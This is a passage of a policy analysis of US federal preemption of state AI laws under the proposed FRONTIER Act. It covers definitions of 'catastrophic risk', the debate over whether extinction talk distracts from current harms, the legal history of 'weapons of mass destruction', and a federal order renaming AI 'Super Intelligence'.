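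Critics argued that development and deployment could not be kept separate in practice. If a hiring model scores older applicants lower, an employer can stop using it, but only the developer can retrain it. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) concludes that the draft threatened laws on discrimination, wages, child safety and the copying of artists' voices, because compliance often requires changing the model. This probably overstates the danger, since a general ban on age discrimination does not "specifically" regulate model development. But 203 state lawmakers feared that companies would argue in court that the draft covered such general laws too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

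In July the FRONTIER Act replaced "development" with three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The table shows how both clauses apply to six kinds of state rule.

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety plans (California, New York, Illinois) | Displaced for three years | Displaced, with no end date |
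| Summaries of training data (AB 2013) | Displaced for three years | Probably survives |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI developers | Probably displaced | Probably survives |
| An order to retrain a biased hiring model | Arguably displaced | Probably survives |
| Incident reports from developers of small models | Unclear | Probably displaced |
| Rules for employers that use hiring software | Survives | Survives |

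AB 2013 probably survives because the FRONTIER Act covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. The California law and its purpose stayed the same between June and July, but a different term in the federal text changed the law's prospects.

### How a broader definition can weaken the states

The FRONTIER Act uses "catastrophic risk" to set both the duties of developers and the limits on states, so changing the definition would change both. For example, a state might require developers to publish their plans for preventing AI trading agents from crashing the stock market. The state could enforce that law because the federal definition excludes losses in share value. If Congress broadened the definition to include market crashes, federal duties would expand, but the state could no longer enforce its law. A broader definition intended to improve safety could therefore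 weaken regulation in the strictest states.

The severity threshold could cause similar disputes. A state might require a plan for incidents that kill 20 people, which is too few to count as catastrophic under the bill. But most precautions against 20 deaths would also help prevent 60, so a developer could argue that the state was in effect regulating catastrophic risk.

The part on incident reporting is broader still. In the US House of Representatives text, it covers safety or security incidents involving any "AI model", but the bill's own reporting duties apply to frontier models. It also refers to "catastrophic harm", which the bill never defines. Suppose a start-up sells hospitals a small model that sorts emergency patients, and a state requires AI developers to report failures of their safety features. The state could no longer enforce that rule against the start-up, and the federal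 government would not require a report either, because the model took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Limiting this part of the clause to frontier models would close the gap.

The bill prohibits states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, but even the word "new" is open to dispute. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they took effect before the federal act. The sponsors evidently disagree, since the FRONTIER Act summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

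The FRONTIER Act would also split some state proposals in two. Utah's HB 286, which failed this year after the White House opposed it, combined a public safety plan with a child protection plan for popular chatbots. The act would probably displace the first plan but not the second, because it exempts laws that protect minors. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, accepts much of that division. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states.

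Trahan's November outline would make the definition of catastrophic risk less important for preemption. It proposes "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they protect people more than the federal act does. The difficult term would then be "more protective", and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide what it means. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours, but only when someone is injured. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours but covers any loss of control, so it would be hard to say which rule is more protective.

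Technology companies object that a floor would leave them with different rules in different states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's estimate that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

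### A limit that depends on the reason given

The FRONTIER Act would also restrict the president. No federal official could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" except through the Act's procedure for emergency orders. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed the procedure.

The weakness of this protection is that it depends on the official's reason for acting. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, he gave no reason in his letter and later referred to "diversion risks". If the bill had been law, he could have argued that he was enforcing export controls, so its time limits and hearing did not apply. The clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a judge could look beyond the stated reason. But Anthropic would have had to show what the real reason was. It would be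 safer to apply the procedure to any order that suspends a frontier model because of what the model can do, whatever the official calls the danger.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Gebru and others worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. All then rated how concerned they were about different risks.

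The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but not less concerned about current harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, presents this as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry.

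The experiments don't settle what happens inside governments. Reading a few headlines is brief compared with years of lobbying, and survey participants don't have to trade one concern against another. A participant can raise her concern about extinction from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale and leave her concern about biased hiring at 7. If she had to divide $100 million between the two problems, any extra money for one would come from the other. Ministers usually have to make that kind of trade-off. The review therefore leaves open whether extinction narratives affect funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

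*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's current harms into steps and questions each one. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and rapid development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if such talk did increase investment, that would not necessarily distract anyone from current harms. The paper accepts that executives could distract from those harms by opposing regulation and calling for self-regulation instead.

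In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which dealt mainly with discrimination, with a weaker one based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast reports that xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law. Their opposition explains this loss of protection against ordinary harms better than fear of extinction does.

A better test of the distraction argument would be to give officials the same incident and the same limited budget, but describe the danger as "catastrophic" to half of them and as "severe" to the rest. If the two groups spent the money differently, the word would have affected spending, which a survey of how concerned people are cannot measure.

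### How small bombs became weapons of mass destruction

American criminal law has already broadened one term for extreme danger, "weapons of mass destruction". In 1948 a United Nations commission defined these as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons of comparable destructive effect. In 1994 the US Congress made using such a weapon a federal crime and took part of its definition from gun law. The legal term therefore includes any "destructive device", such as an explosive bomb or grenade of any size, or a missile with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive.

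Prosecutors have brought weapon-of-mass-destruction charges over very different attacks. The truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995, and the pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three in 2013. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, whose underwear bomb failed to bring down an airliner in 2009 and killed nobody, pleaded guilty to attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, among other crimes, and received a life sentence. Prosecutors also charged Eric Harroun, an army veteran, with conspiring to use such a weapon, in his case a rocket-propelled grenade in Syria. He later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and went free.

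The definition of "weapon of mass destruction" in each law mattered more than the shared name. The criminal definition was broad enough to include a pipe bomb, but it did not control how the government prepared for attacks. In 1996 Congress passed a law that paid to train local emergency crews for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, but it covered only weapons that could harm a significant number of people through poison, disease or radiation.

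Officials can still be tempted to stretch a label when existing powers are attached to it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order designating illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. He also told officials to consider whether the threat justified military support for law enforcement, which a federal statute allows in emergencies involving such weapons. If the FRONTIER Act became law, an administration that wanted to suspend an AI model would have a similar reason to stretch "imminent catastrophic risk". The criminal law of 1994 has no minimum number of victims, but the bill's thresholds of fifty victims and $1 billion would make stretching the term harder, because officials would need at least some argument that losses on that scale were possible.

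### From "artificial" to "super"

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

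The stated reason is that current systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, so the old name no longer reflects their capabilities. Trump had also complained at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*. Hindustan Times describes the change as an effort to improve AI's public image and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter safeguards and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

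The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory definition of "artificial intelligence", which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This definition covers even a spam filter. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes very little for most companies, since it places no duties on private parties and has no penalties. Outside the order, Trump has gone further. In October he called people who use the old term "the enemy", and in November he wrote that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not explain who would have to use the new term.

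Researchers and AI companies already used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban "artificial superintelligence". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the ban would cover AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. A ban that used the federal definition of superintelligence would also prohibit spam filters.

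Using "Super Intelligence" for everything from payroll software to Mythos could obscure real warnings. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. If an agency quoted him in a report that used the term so broadly, readers could not tell which systems worried him. The agency could avoid the problem by describing what a system can do, such as outperform experts in most fields.

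The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. The order does not require the White House to publish the proposal. A Newsweek article of 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), still gives the existing statutory definition and mentions no replacement.

A new definition could matter far more than the new name, but only Congress can adopt it. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of "AI" from the same statute. If Congress narrowed that definition to systems that surpass human experts in most fields, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could fall outside the FRONTIER Act because it was mediocre at several subjects, even if it was excellent at hacking. The change would also make state laws on ordinary hiring software even safer from preemption.

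So far the order has mainly led to inconsistent wording. Giella found that the State Department describes one programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times lower on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve the new one for models at or near superintelligence.

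The word changed across the federal government while the legal definition stayed the same, which makes this close to a natural experiment. Ten weeks later, the visible effects are mostly on websites and in document titles. Any effect on people's views may take longer, and it could work against the order's aim. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophic AI made people more worried about catastrophe, and many such headlines use the word "superintelligence".

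### Events as the rival explanation

Events may shape government priorities more than words or definitions do. The June 2026 executive order, which focuses on hacking, followed alarm over Mythos. California's definition of catastrophic risk had been in force for five months by then, but the White House did not adopt it. President Trump had earlier revoked Biden's broader order, so a new danger seems to have changed the administration's mind after years of warnings about catastrophe had failed to do so.

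Public pressure also depends on what people see around them. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters in November's elections said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. They may have been thinking of electricity bills and jobs as much as of dangerous models.

Events explain the timing of government action better than its scope. Mythos alarmed both the White House and Trahan, but the executive order covers only one kind of capability, while the FRONTIER Act also covers biological weapons and loss of control. Events can also change definitions. The FRONTIER Act lists help with a "cyber weapon" as a harm, which SB 53 had left out a year earlier, before Mythos.

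Definitions affect which events officials hear about. SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the warnings its staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face, and Californian officials, who never received those warnings, could not respond to them. A broader definition, such as the one in the Moran bill, might have given the federal government an earlier chance to act.
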